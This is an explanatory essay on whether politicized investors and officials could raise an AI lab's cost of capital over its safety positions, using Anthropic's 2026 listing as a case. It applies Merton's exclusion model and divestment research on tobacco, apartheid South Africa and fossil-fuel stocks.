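# How politicized capital markets reward or punish AI labs' safety positions

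## Safety positions, investor politics and the cost of capital

AI labs are the companies that build the most capable AI models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are the best known of those that mainly do this, while Google and Meta run labs inside much larger businesses. The labs also tell the public how dangerous they think AI may become and what they will and won't do about it. In the United States, some of these statements have become partisan issues. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported in September that allies of President Donald Trump were casting Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as the face of AI "doomerism". A month later, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must file with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. In it, the company warned prospective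 shareholders that its views on AI safety could make it a political target, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Most AI labs spend far more than they earn, and investors cover the difference. If a lab refuses the military some use of its model, or asks Congress to regulate the industry, investors who dislike this might punish it financially, and investors who like it might reward it. Politicians might get the same result by pressuring investors. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, Amodei said, "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure" (NPR, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026). One can try to estimate what keeping such a promise costs a lab financially.

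### What counts as a safety position

A safety position is an AI lab's public commitment or policy stance on risk. The ones that matter to investors are usage limits, release conditions, support for laws and political spending.

*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) defended two usage limits, which are rules about what customers may do with a model. Anthropic would not let the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. Amodei thought the surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. He thought fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to defence, but that current models were too unreliable to run them. Usage limits don't always offend the right. Amodei also wrote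 that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars of revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, a decision that China hawks in both parties would presumably applaud.

Release conditions are promises about what a lab must do before it trains or launches a model. The standard example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary document that has gone through nine versions since September 2023 and has loosened. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards to keep the risk acceptable. A rewrite took effect in February 2026. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect that July, Anthropic sets out what the whole industry ought to do and adds that it cannot commit to doing so alone. It still promises to delay in some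 situations involving models that can automate AI research, such as when it has a clear lead over every competitor, or when all competitors with such models have strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. In other situations, it would "strongly consider" a pause.

Anthropic said it made the change because a lab that stops alone lets the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. That reason concerns rivals and doesn't mention shareholders. A lab can therefore soften a safety position without any investor having complained, so a softened position alone is poor evidence that investors disciplined the lab.

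The looser text has not stopped Anthropic from holding back. Amodei disclosed in November 2026 that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he said the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

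A lab loses less ground by supporting safety laws than by acting alone, because a law binds its rivals too. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, California's bill on the developers of the most powerful AI systems. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed federal legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a managed pace for the most advanced models. Critics say labs want rules to shut out competitors, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledged that his advocacy gets Anthropic accused of "regulatory capture".

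AI companies and investors also put their own money into political campaigns over AI regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) reports that the group has ties to one Democratic and one Republican super PAC, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Press reports presented the gift as help for candidates, but Anthropic (2026), announcing another $20 million in July, wrote that neither donation could go towards influencing any candidate's election. Leading the Future, on the opposing side, planned to spend $125 million in 2026 on electing supporters of lighter regulation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Capital Brief's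 *Anthropic donates USD20m to US political group backing AI regulation* reports that executives of OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future.

These positions would affect investors in different ways. A usage limit loses the company a customer, and a release condition postpones sales. An endorsement, or $40 million in donations, costs a company of Anthropic's size almost nothing directly, but it may turn officeholders against the company.

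### How a company pays for money

A young company usually raises money in private rounds, selling new shares to a few chosen buyers such as venture capital funds or larger technology companies. It can also borrow from banks or bondholders, and then it owes interest even if it makes no profit. Finally, it can list its shares on a stock exchange, where anyone with a brokerage account may buy them. Anthropic's listing raised $81.3 billion, a record.

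The cost of capital is the yearly return investors require to fund a company. For a loan, it is roughly the interest rate. Shares have no stated rate, but the required return affects their price, because investors who require a higher return will pay less today for the same future profits.

A hypothetical lab needs to raise $10 billion, after which it will pay its owners $8 billion a year forever. If investors require an annual return of 8%, the company is worth $100 billion ($8 billion divided by 0.08), and the new investors get a tenth of it for their $10 billion. If investors require 10%, the company is worth only $80 billion, and the new investors get an eighth. The founders and earlier backers then receive about $200 million a year less, even though the lab's business is the same.

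Two percentage points is a big jump. If the required return rises by only half a percentage point, or 50 basis points, the company is worth about $94 billion and the new investors' stake is 10.6%. Investors could also reward the lab for its caution. If those who admire it accepted a 7.5% return, the company would be worth about $107 billion and would sell only a 9.4% stake.

A company's value is more sensitive to the required return when its payments to owners are growing. If they grow at a steady rate, the value is next year's payment divided by the difference between the required return and the growth rate. A lab that will pay out $4 billion next year, growing at 4% a year, is also worth $100 billion at a required return of 8%. At 8.5%, its value falls to about $89 billion, a loss of 11%, compared with 6% for the company with flat payments. Investors in AI labs are paying mostly for future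 profits, so in principle a change in the cost of capital should affect a lab's value more than a water utility's. In practice, buyers who expect a lab's shares to double in a couple of years are unlikely to bargain over half a percentage point of required return.

After a company lists, it receives nothing when investors trade its shares with one another. But a lower share price makes its next share sale more expensive for existing owners and reduces the pay of employees who hold stock.

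A safety position can lower a lab's value by reducing the payments its owners expect or by raising the return investors require. Only the second raises the cost of capital, but people often describe both as the market "punishing" the company. Suppose our lab with flat payments turns down a contract that would have brought its owners $400 million a year. Payments fall to $7.6 billion, and at 8% even investors who had no objection to the refusal would value the company at $95 billion. The company would also be worth $95 billion if it kept the contract but investors disliked something it had said and raised their required return to about 8.4%.

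Much of what commentators say about Anthropic concerns lost business, which can worry investors whatever their politics. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that if the company makes safety decisions that hurt profits, "the stock price will react" and investors will have reason to pressure it. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* told investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what the company earns from its best models.

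Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose, in its case to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly so that humanity benefits in the long run. This legal form gives directors room to choose caution over profit, but investors can respond by paying less for the shares. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* raised the possibility that some investors would discount the stock because of this legal form.

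### ESG investing and the backlash

Investors have tried before to change what companies do about a contested risk, and politicians have tried to stop them. Environmental, social and governance (ESG) investors consider matters such as a company's carbon emissions, treatment of workers or board independence when they choose investments or try to influence the companies they invest in. Some have ethical aims. Others say only that these matters affect profits, since an oil company that ignores climate policy may end up owning fields it can't use.

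The dispute over ESG is largely about who holds money for whom. Part of a schoolteacher's pay in a Republican-run state goes to a public pension fund, whose trustees are often elected officials or their appointees. The fund hires asset managers, firms that invest other people's money for a fee. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street are the three at the centre of the dispute. They put much of the money into index funds, which hold every company on a published list, such as the S&P 500 list of large American companies, generally in proportion to size. The teacher gets the gains and losses, but the manager has usually had the right to cast the votes that come with the shares.

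An investor can press a company by exit, which means selling its securities or refusing to buy them, or by voice, which means voting and arguing as an owner. The terms come from the economist Albert Hirschman, who applied them in 1970 to customers and members of organisations. An index fund can hardly use exit, because it has to hold whatever is in its index. That leaves voice, and the three big managers have a lot of it because together they hold about a fifth of the shares of a typical large American company. The industry calls their voting and their talks with company managements stewardship.

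Around 2020 the managers began to use this voice more openly on climate change. BlackRock's chief executive, Larry Fink, wrote to company heads that climate risk would reshape finance. In May 2021 all three firms voted for some of the dissident candidates that a small fund, Engine No. 1, had nominated to ExxonMobil's board, and three of the candidates won seats.

Around this time, Republican officials began to object, especially in states that produce oil, gas and coal. They said the managers' duty was to earn returns for pensioners, but the managers were using votes attached to other people's savings to push companies that employed people and paid taxes in the officials' states toward policies that no legislature had passed. The managers replied that climate risk was a financial risk and that watching it was part of their duty. The officials could act on their objections because they had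 a say in where public money went. In 2021, Texas passed a law against putting state money with financial firms that "boycott" energy companies. Other states followed with their own anti-ESG laws, which bar public bodies from investing in or contracting with firms judged to act on ESG grounds, or limit public funds' own use of such grounds. Opponents noted that a treasurer who drops a bank over its climate policy is also choosing on grounds other than price and return. That seems logically right to me, although supporters could answer that they were only undoing a political choice somebody else had made first.

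The anti-ESG campaign is a useful comparison for AI labs because its effects can be measured. Some states passed laws and others didn't, and each law has a date, so economists could compare borrowing costs, fund flows and shareholder votes before and after. One difference is that anti-ESG officials mostly targeted financial firms for what those firms asked of other companies, whereas an AI lab takes its own safety position, and its investors may have no view on it.

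### Where the pressure comes from

Some pressure comes from investors' own convictions rather than from government. A venture capitalist who thinks safety rules will stifle the industry may skip the next funding round of a lab that supports them, while a wealthy donor who worries about AI may accept a lower return to back a cautious lab. The effect on a lab's cost of capital depends on how many other investors are willing to step in, and on what terms.

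Pressure can also come from politicians who direct public money. A state treasurer or pension board can order a fund to sell a company's shares, or take business away from an asset manager until it changes how it votes. These officials answer to voters but control money that belongs to pensioners or taxpayers, and their immediate target may be the asset manager rather than the AI company. Such pressure does not come only from Republicans. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a national wealth fund that would receive half the shares of the big AI companies, Axios reported, which would make the government a highly influential shareholder.

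The government can also act on a company directly, without going through investors, by cancelling contracts, restricting exports or opening investigations. When Anthropic held to its two usage limits in February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would have the company designated a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) described this label as historically reserved for US adversaries. By June, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) was presenting the government's power to shut the company down as a difficulty for its planned listing.

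Pressure from any of these sources can lower a lab's share price, so people confuse one source with another. If the Pentagon drops a lab and the lab's shares fall by 5%, investors may simply have subtracted the lost contracts from their forecasts. In that case, they only passed on pressure from the government. Similarly, an asset manager may quietly avoid a lab's shares because a state treasurer has threatened to withdraw pension money. From outside, this looks like the manager's own preference, but it would end if the treasurer lost the next election.

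The lab's remedies differ too. It can replace hostile investors with friendlier ones, at a cost that can be calculated as above. It is harder for the lab to respond when a treasurer threatens an asset manager, because the lab is not a party to the dispute. It can take the government to court, as Anthropic did.

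## How investors who refuse to buy raise a company's cost of capital

When some investors refuse to own a company's shares, other investors have to hold more of them than they wanted at the old price. The price falls until they are willing to keep the extra shares, and the company's cost of capital rises. Finance researchers call the refusal "exclusion", or "divestment" when the investor sells shares it already has.

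The stock's price may fall a lot or hardly at all, depending on how much wealth the investors who refuse to buy control, how large and volatile the company is, and whether investors can buy another asset whose price moves much like the stock's.

### Fewer people to share the risk

The standard formula comes from *A Simple Model of Capital Market Equilibrium with Incomplete Information* (Merton, 1987). Merton started from the fact that most investors own only a small fraction of the available stocks, and he assumed that each investor knows about only some companies and buys stock only in those. Investors who refuse to buy a company's stock for ethical or political reasons affect its price in the same way, so the formula also applies to them. *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior* (Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner, 2001) models the case of polluters. When green investors avoid polluters'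 stock, its risk is shared among fewer investors, and the price drops.

Part of the movement in a share's price follows the whole stock market. Anyone who owns stocks bears that risk, and what they earn for bearing it barely changes when some investors exclude one company. The rest of the movement comes from the company itself. An AI lab might lose a lawsuit, for example, or release a model that nobody wants. An investor with 0.1% of her money in the lab can ignore such events, but one with 10% in it can't and will want a higher return.

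In Merton's model, the extra return an investor wants for bearing a company's own risk is g × v × w. The term g measures how much she dislikes risk, v is the variance (volatility squared) of the part of the share's yearly return that is unrelated to the market, and w is the fraction of her wealth invested in the company.

If nobody excludes the company, each investor puts a fraction w of her wealth in it, where w is the company's share of the whole market. She then wants an extra return of g × v × w.

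Now suppose that investors who control a fraction L of all wealth refuse to hold the company. The others control 1 − L, and between them they must hold all of it. Each now has w/(1 − L) of her wealth in the company and wants g × v × w/(1 − L). Subtract what investors wanted before, and the increase in the cost of capital is:

extra return = g × v × w × L/(1 − L)

The last term grows slowly at first and then quickly. It is about 0.05 when the owners of 5% of wealth refuse to buy, 1 when the owners of 50% refuse, and 4 when the owners of 80% refuse.

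Merton illustrated how large the penalty can get with a hypothetical $200 million company in a $2 trillion market, owned by 22,500 of the market's 45 million investors. The company is only a ten-thousandth of the market, but with so few shareholders, each has to keep about a fifth of her wealth in it. Its required return came out more than three percentage points higher than if every investor had known about it. The penalty therefore depends on the company's size relative to the wealth of the people willing to own it.

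### An example with an AI lab

If a listed lab is worth $1.75 trillion, roughly Anthropic's size after its listing, and the whole stock market is worth $70 trillion, then w is 2.5%. If the part of the lab's return unrelated to the market has a volatility of 40% a year, v is 0.16. With g at 3, investors want an extra return of 1.2 percentage points a year for bearing the lab's own risk, even when none of them excludes the stock.

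To turn a higher required return into a lower price, suppose investors initially require 10% a year and expect the lab's payments to owners to grow by 5% a year. Dividing next year's payment by the difference between the two, as before, gives these results:

| Share of wealth that excludes the lab | Rise in required return | Fall in share price | Loss on an $81 billion share sale |
|---|---|---|---|
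| 2% | 2 basis points | 0.5% | $0.4 billion |
| 5% | 6 basis points | 1.2% | $1.0 billion |
| 30% | 51 basis points | 9.3% | $7.6 billion |
| 50% | 120 basis points | 19% | $15.7 billion |

If the owners of 5% of all wealth refused to buy a lab's shares in a sale the size of Anthropic's, the lab would raise about $1 billion less for the same shares. Existing owners would lose more, at least on paper, because the price of every share would fall. A 1.2% fall would take about $22 billion off the value of a $1.75 trillion company.

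Merton thought 2 was a reasonable value for g and used a variance of 0.08 for a typical stock. With his numbers, the rise in required return is a third as large, about 2 basis points at 5% exclusion and 17 at 30%, which would lower the price by 0.4% and 3.3%. The penalty would also halve if investors could choose freely among $140 trillion of stocks around the world, because it is inversely proportional to the size of the market they invest in.

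### Why Berk and van Binsbergen find almost no effect

*The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2025) gives the best-known sceptical estimate. It estimates how much the required return on a whole class of "dirty" stocks rises, compared with "clean" stocks, when socially conscious investors refuse to hold them. The increase is approximately the extra return investors get for holding stocks at all, times the dirty stocks' share of the market, times L/(1 − L), times (1 − ρ²), where L is the share of wealth held by the investors who refuse and ρ is the correlation between the returns on the clean and dirty portfolios.

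This is the formula above with different inputs. Merton's g × v becomes the market's risk premium times (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the clean and dirty portfolios and (1 − ρ²) is the fraction of the dirty portfolio's variation that the clean one can't match. Berk and van Binsbergen used a premium of 6% and a correlation of 0.93. They treated American companies left out of FTSE's socially responsible index as dirty, and these made up 27% of the market. About 2% of mutual fund money was in ESG funds. With these inputs, the effect on the cost of capital is only 0.44 basis points.

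The effect on the cost of capital is small partly because few investors exclude any stocks, and partly because the clean and dirty portfolios are close substitutes. Their returns have a correlation of 0.93, so only about 14% of the variation in the dirty portfolio's returns is unrelated to the clean portfolio's. The remaining investors can swap some clean stocks for the unwanted dirty ones with little change in risk, so a tiny discount is enough to persuade them.

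Berk and van Binsbergen also estimated the effect on the cost of capital under other assumptions. It was 0.79 basis points with a narrower definition of dirty stocks and a correlation of 0.8, and 10.6 basis points with the highest estimate they found of socially conscious money's share, 33%. They concluded that socially conscious investors would need over 80% of the market to have a significant effect. They also found that when FTSE added companies to its socially responsible index, the share price rose by about 0.24% on average, which was not statistically distinguishable from no change.

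In *Sustainable Investing*, Pastor, Stambaugh and Taylor (2024) put Berk and van Binsbergen's inputs into a model they had published in 2021 and got nearly the same figure, 0.49 basis points. But they warned readers not to conclude that divestment is ineffective in general. If half of all wealth excluded the dirty stocks, the same calculation would give 24 basis points. The two teams agree about the mechanism. The result depends mostly on how many investors take part, and few have taken part in ESG investing in the United States.

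Exclusion by investors raises the cost of capital more for a single AI lab than for Berk and van Binsbergen's portfolio of dirty stocks. If 2% of wealth excludes the lab, the penalty in the example is 2.4 basis points, more than five times their 0.44, although the lab is a tenth of the size of all the dirty stocks. The penalty is larger because company-specific shocks tend to average out across hundreds of companies. With a volatility of about 15%, the dirty portfolio's own variance is roughly 0.003, compared with the 0.16 assumed for the lab.

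That comparison assumes that nothing else on the market resembles the lab. If shares in Google, the chipmakers and rival labs rise and fall with it, investors can use them as substitutes, and v should include only the variance that the substitutes can't match. If they match half the variance, the penalty halves. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) models the extreme case, in which dirty firms are perfect substitutes for one another. If some investors divest from just one firm, they swap its shares with other investors for shares in other dirty firms, and no price moves. The size of the penalty therefore depends largely on how much investors think the leading labs differ from each other.

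### When the penalty would change a company's mind

In Heinkel and colleagues' model, a polluter cleans up only if the higher cost of capital outweighs the cost of cleaning up. With inputs they considered realistic, more than 20% of investors had to refuse to buy polluters' shares before any polluter reformed. At the time, ethical investors held at most 10% of funds.

An AI lab deciding whether to drop a safety position would face a similar comparison. In the example above, exclusion by the owners of 5% of wealth costs shareholders $22 billion. Managers who cared only about the share price would drop the position if it were worth less than that to the company, for instance in customers' trust or the ability to hire researchers. They would also count the business the position loses directly, which could easily be the larger cost for a lab that turns down large contracts.

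Exclusion also changes who owns the company. Berk and van Binsbergen point out that socially conscious investors probably sell their shares to people who care less, so the new owners are unlikely to push the company to reform. If investors who dislike an AI lab's safety rules sell, the remaining shareholders are on average more comfortable with those rules, and the lab's managers should have an easier time at the next annual meeting, although the share price will be somewhat lower.

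### Private rounds, index funds and admirers

Merton's formula describes a market with many buyers who each take a small stake, but a lab that hasn't listed its shares may be negotiating with three or four. Suppose it wants to raise $10 billion and has three offers, which value the company at $100 billion, $97 billion and $85 billion, including the new money. If the highest bidder withdraws because of the lab's politics, the lab takes the next offer and sells 10.3% of itself instead of 10%. However large the bidder is, losing it costs the lab only the difference between its offer and the next one. If the two highest bidders both withdraw, perhaps because the same officials have pressured them, the lab has to sell 11.8%.

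Berk and van Binsbergen similarly think that refusing to fund a profitable project achieves little, because other investors will fund it. In their view, an investor has more influence by funding projects that would lose money, since nobody else would. The argument is weaker for very large rounds. If a lab needs $30 billion and only three investors can put in $10 billion each, nobody can replace one who refuses, so the round will be smaller.

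Merton also assumed that investors could borrow and sell short freely (short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less). A diversified fund doesn't need to borrow to raise the share of its money in a lab from 2.5% to 2.6%. But many investors can't make even that small a change, including index funds and funds with caps on how much they may put in one company. That leaves the unwanted shares to a smaller group, such as hedge funds, which may need loans to buy them.

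Suppose half of all wealth sits in index funds that always hold the market weight. If another 5% excludes the lab, the remaining 45% has to absorb the shares, and the penalty is about 13 basis points instead of 6. If 30% excludes it, only 20% is left to absorb them, and the penalty is 180 basis points instead of 51. The lab would then lose more than a quarter of its value. A politically motivated boycott on that scale seems unlikely, but the example suggests that the simple formula may understate the penalty for a company as large as a leading AI lab.

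Other investors like what a company stands for. In the model of Pastor and colleagues, people who enjoy owning green companies accept a lower return on them, which makes capital cheaper for those companies even if nobody divests. The effect depends on the average taste across all investors, weighted by wealth. Opposing tastes, as with AI safety, offset each other. If investors with 10% of wealth want one percentage point more return from a cautious lab, and investors with another 10% would accept one point less, the lab's cost of capital stays the same.

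Strong admirers can move a lab's share price further than strong opponents, because admirers can keep buying, while opponents who own no shares can do more only by selling short. In the example, if 5% of wealth belonged to people who would accept a return four percentage points lower, they would cut the lab's required return by 20 basis points and raise its share price by about 4%. Refusers with the same wealth would lower the price by only 1.2%. But the admirers would have to put about a tenth of their money into one company, which few pension funds would do, though a few wealthy individuals might.

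Some investors seem to accept lower returns for the sake of their values. Pastor and colleagues cite Barber, Morse and Yasuda, who found that venture capital funds with a social goal earned 4.7 percentage points a year less than ordinary ones. Part of that gap could come from what the funds bought or how well they chose it, rather than from investors' willingness to give up returns. Pastor and colleagues also describe experiments in which investors paid more for sustainable investments, but didn't pay any extra when the environmental benefit was ten times larger. If investors in AI labs are similar, some might pay more for a lab with a reputation for caution without considering how much safer that caution makes anyone.

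### Selling or voting

Berk and van Binsbergen recommend that socially conscious investors buy shares and vote them. Broccardo and colleagues give the most complete argument for this. In their model, each company either harms society or pays a fixed cost to stop, and some investors put a little weight on other people's welfare.

If shareholders had a binding vote on whether a company should stop a harmful activity, a diversified shareholder would bear only a tiny share of the cost because she owns so little of the company, while the benefit to society might be large. Even slight concern for others would be enough to make her vote to stop the harm. So if most shareholders cared slightly about others, every company would stop its harmful activities.

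Divestment demands more of investors than shareholder voting does. The seller gives up returns, her sale barely moves the price, and investors who don't care about the harm buy the shares. Broccardo and colleagues illustrate this with the chemical company DuPont, whose pollution did $350 million of harm that it could have avoided for $19 million. If all firms were like DuPont, voting would clean them all up as long as most shareholders would give up 19 cents for a gain to society of $331 million. For divestment to do the same, every investor would have to be willing to give up 19 cents for a gain of only $4.70. Divestment can still do better than voting when most investors are purely selfish, because the majority then votes for the harm, but neither strategy solves the problem completely in that case.

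Divestors also have trouble keeping their word. Once enough companies have reformed, investors who promised to hold only clean firms will be tempted to buy dirty ones, which make more profit but whose shares cost the same. Large public funds can make more credible promises because outsiders can check their holdings. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, for example, publishes all of its investments.

The model assumes that everybody knows what the harm is and how large it is, but investors in AI labs don't agree on that. One shareholder may think a lab does harm by selling to the military without limits, and another may think it does harm by refusing. The opinion with more shares behind it wins the vote, so shareholders could remove a safety position as easily as defend one.

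Founders can also prevent outside shareholders from ever getting a decisive vote. Broccardo and colleagues mention requirements for large majorities and share classes with unequal voting rights. Even a company whose shareholders want it to behave well may attract a buyer who doesn't. If a lab is worth $95 billion with its usage limits and $100 billion without them, someone could buy it for $97 billion and gain $3 billion by dropping the limits. A small shareholder who likes the limits still has good reason to sell, since her refusal won't stop the sale. Broccardo and colleagues note that American companies have become hard to take over when most shareholders object, which reduces this danger.

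They also admit that their model leaves out publicity, where selling has an advantage over voting. A vote makes the news perhaps twice, when it is announced and when it is counted, while a divestment campaign makes the news each time a famous person or institution joins, and may change what others think of the company. A small group that could never win a shareholder vote can still embarrass a company this way. That embarrassment may matter more to an AI lab than a few basis points on its cost of capital, particularly if customers and employees are paying attention.

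Saint-Jean (2025), in *Exit or Voice?*, tested the two strategies on American mutual funds, which he classified by their holdings and votes. Voting and engagement generally got companies to behave more responsibly, especially when directors were up for re-election. The threat to sell worked mainly at companies where the chief executive's wealth depended heavily on the share price. That fits the theory reasonably well, because a small price drop matters little to a company's budget but more to an executive with a fortune in its stock.

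### Buying on condition

Even investors who can't or won't vote may have a better option than refusing to buy. In *Socially Responsible Divestment*, Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier (2023) compared excluding a harmful industry with what they call tilting, which means avoiding most of the industry but holding the companies that have taken steps to reduce the harm. Their example is an oil company that develops renewable energy. Its managers gain nothing by reforming if investors shun it regardless, but if investors will buy after a reform, the share price rises and rewards the managers.

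Sceptics of exit mostly ask whether selling shares makes it more expensive for a company to raise new money. Edmans and colleagues answer part of their case by stressing that the share price also rewards or punishes managers for what they have already done, even if the company isn't selling any shares. An investor who refuses on principle to hold shares in any AI lab gives no individual lab a reason to change. If she instead invests only in labs with a particular policy, labs have a reason to adopt it, whether it is more cautious or less.

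Tilting requires investors to know what a company has done. Edmans and colleagues found that if the corrective action isn't public, an investor might not tilt even when she could investigate privately. Outsiders can easily check whether a lab has published a usage limit, but it is much harder to check whether the lab enforces that limit with every customer.

In one version of the model in *Socially Responsible Divestment*, where the investor can't commit to future trades, companies reform only if her social concern is moderate. A reformed company is still in a harmful business, so buying its shares does more harm by helping it expand. A very concerned investor will therefore stay away even after good news about reform, and managers who foresee this don't reform. An investor who thinks all frontier AI development is reckless would have the same trouble persuading a lab that she would invest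 if it improved its safeguards.

In that version, reporting a company's social performance in more detail can also weaken managers' incentive to reform, because the share price then reflects the cost of reform more fully. A lab that published exactly how much revenue it lost to each safety rule might find those rules harder to keep.

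## What divestment did to tobacco, South African and fossil-fuel stocks

Many investors have avoided tobacco, alcohol and gambling companies for decades. In the 1980s, American universities and public pension funds sold shares in companies that did business in apartheid South Africa, and more recently some investors have dropped fossil-fuel producers. Economists' estimates of how much these refusals raised the companies' cost of capital range from nothing to more than three percentage points a year, partly because the cost of capital is hard to observe.

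Once a higher required return has pushed a company's share price down, the shares earn more than similar ones, because buyers pay less for the same profits. Researchers therefore treat a low share price relative to profits, or unusually high returns over many years, as evidence that shunning a stock hurt the company. But good luck also raises returns, and returns are low while the shunning is still spreading and the price is falling.

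### Tobacco, alcohol and gambling

The best-known study is Hong and Kacperczyk's *The price of sin* (2009), which identified 193 American "sin" companies in tobacco, alcohol and gambling between 1926 and 2006 and compared them with companies selling food, soft drinks, entertainment, meals and hotel rooms. Its main results start in 1965 because tobacco became disreputable only around the time of the Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking and cancer.

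Institutions held about 23% of the shares of a typical sin company, compared with 28% for similar companies. The gap came from institutions that fear public criticism, such as pension funds and universities. Mutual funds and independent investment advisers (a group that includes hedge funds) held as much of the sin stocks as of the others. An average of 1.3 analysts followed each sin stock, compared with 1.7 for similar companies.

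A portfolio of sin stocks earned 26 basis points a month more than the comparison companies, or about 3% a year, after adjustment for company size and other common influences on returns. Sin stocks were also 15% to 20% cheaper relative to profits or book value. To convert this discount into a cost of capital, Hong and Kacperczyk assumed that investors require a return of 12% a year from an ordinary company whose payments to them grow 4% a year. On those assumptions, a 17% lower price implies a required return about 1.6 percentage points higher, which they rounded to 2.

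Tobacco companies may have been lucky. Investors feared ruinous lawsuits over smoking, and the companies survived them. Without tobacco, sin stocks' extra return falls to 21 basis points a month, or 2.5% a year, and is only weakly significant. Hong and Kacperczyk conceded that if they also removed gambling, another industry that may have had unexpectedly good news, they could hardly get a significant result. But the price discount stayed about as large without tobacco, and 112 sin companies in Canada and seven European countries, where tobacco firms faced much less litigation, also earned an extra 2.5% a year between 1985 and 2006.

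Hong and Kacperczyk also looked at 1947 to 1965, when tobacco was losing its good reputation. Tobacco stocks did worse than the market by about 3% a year, which added up to roughly 40%. This is what one would expect if investors were gradually leaving, but people were also learning that cigarettes cause cancer, which was bad for future sales. Hong and Kacperczyk warned against reading too much into the result.

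*Sin Stocks Revisited* (Blitz and Fabozzi, 2017) instead attributes the high returns to two traits of sin companies, high profits and cautious expansion, which tend to go with high returns in every industry. From 1963 to 2016, American alcohol, tobacco and weapons stocks beat the return that their exposure to the market would justify by 0.47% a month, nearly 6% a year. Once Blitz and Fabozzi allowed for the two traits, this excess was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Over shorter periods, the excess in Europe turned slightly negative after the same adjustment, and the excess in Japan was not significant even before it.

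Others have reached similar conclusions. In *Sin Stocks Are Profitable*, Swedroe reports that Richey found an excess return of 2.5% to 2.9% a year, which shrank to 0.1% after the same adjustment. Alpha Architect (2016), an investment firm, reports that Adamsson and Hoepner traced the premium to the high returns of small companies.

The adjustment may go too far, however. If shunning raises a company's cost of capital, the company will invest less, so adjusting for low investment would remove part of the effect of shunning. Blitz and Fabozzi tested returns, so their result also doesn't directly explain why sin stocks were so cheap relative to profits. Exclusion may have raised these companies' cost of capital, but probably by much less than the usually quoted 2.5%.

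### South Africa

The campaign against apartheid was broader than the avoidance of tobacco stocks, and its goal was to get companies to leave South Africa. Shareholders pressed managements, public funds sold shares, and in 1986 Congress imposed sanctions over President Reagan's veto.

Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999), in *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, used event studies, which measure how far a share price moves around an announcement beyond what the market as a whole explains. The announcements covered new laws, shareholder pressure, and companies' decisions to leave South Africa. None had much discernible effect on the value of banks and companies with South African operations, or on South Africa's own financial markets. The study found weak evidence that institutions held more of a company's shares after it left, so the boycott may have changed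 who owned the companies while barely changing their share prices.

Their explanation is that the companies had very little business in South Africa. This is a plausible reason for the small effect of sanctions, since a law that closes a subsidiary earning 1% of a company's profits can't cost its owners much more than 1%. It doesn't explain why selling shares had so little effect. An investor who boycotts a company sells all her shares, however small the South African subsidiary, so the pressure on the price should depend on how much money the boycotters control.

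Perhaps the divesting investors held too little stock to move prices, or other investors expected any boycott to be short because a company could end it at little cost by selling the subsidiary that prompted it. Event studies also miss slow changes. If a fund debates divestment for two years, the price will have adjusted before the announcement. A drop of half a percent is also hard to distinguish from ordinary daily movements.

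Companies did leave South Africa, although their share prices gave them little reason to. Bad publicity at home and the prospect of unrest in South Africa probably mattered more. Similarly, a controversial usage limit may affect only a small part of an AI lab's business. Investors then have little reason to care about the limit, but for the same reason the lab may give it up to end an embarrassing dispute.

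### Fossil fuels and the carbon premium

Divestment from fossil fuels is harder to study, because investors may want a higher return from big emitters for reasons unrelated to ethics. For example, a government might tax carbon, or a new technology might make coal plants worthless. *Do Investors Care about Carbon Risk?* (Bolton and Kacperczyk, 2020) found that American companies with higher total emissions earned higher returns, after allowing for size and other known influences. Bolton's slides on the work put the difference at 2% to 4% a year for each standard deviation of emissions. Their *Global Pricing of Carbon Transition Risk* then reported this "carbon premium" among more than 14,400 companies in 77 countries.

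"Do Investors Care about Carbon Risk?" (Bolton and Kacperczyk, 2021) found that US companies with higher carbon emissions had higher stock returns, but it attributed little of this premium to divestment. Institutions avoided some companies in a few industries known for high emissions, but this could not fully explain the premium. The paper suggests that investors mainly wanted higher returns in exchange for bearing the risk of climate policy or new technology.

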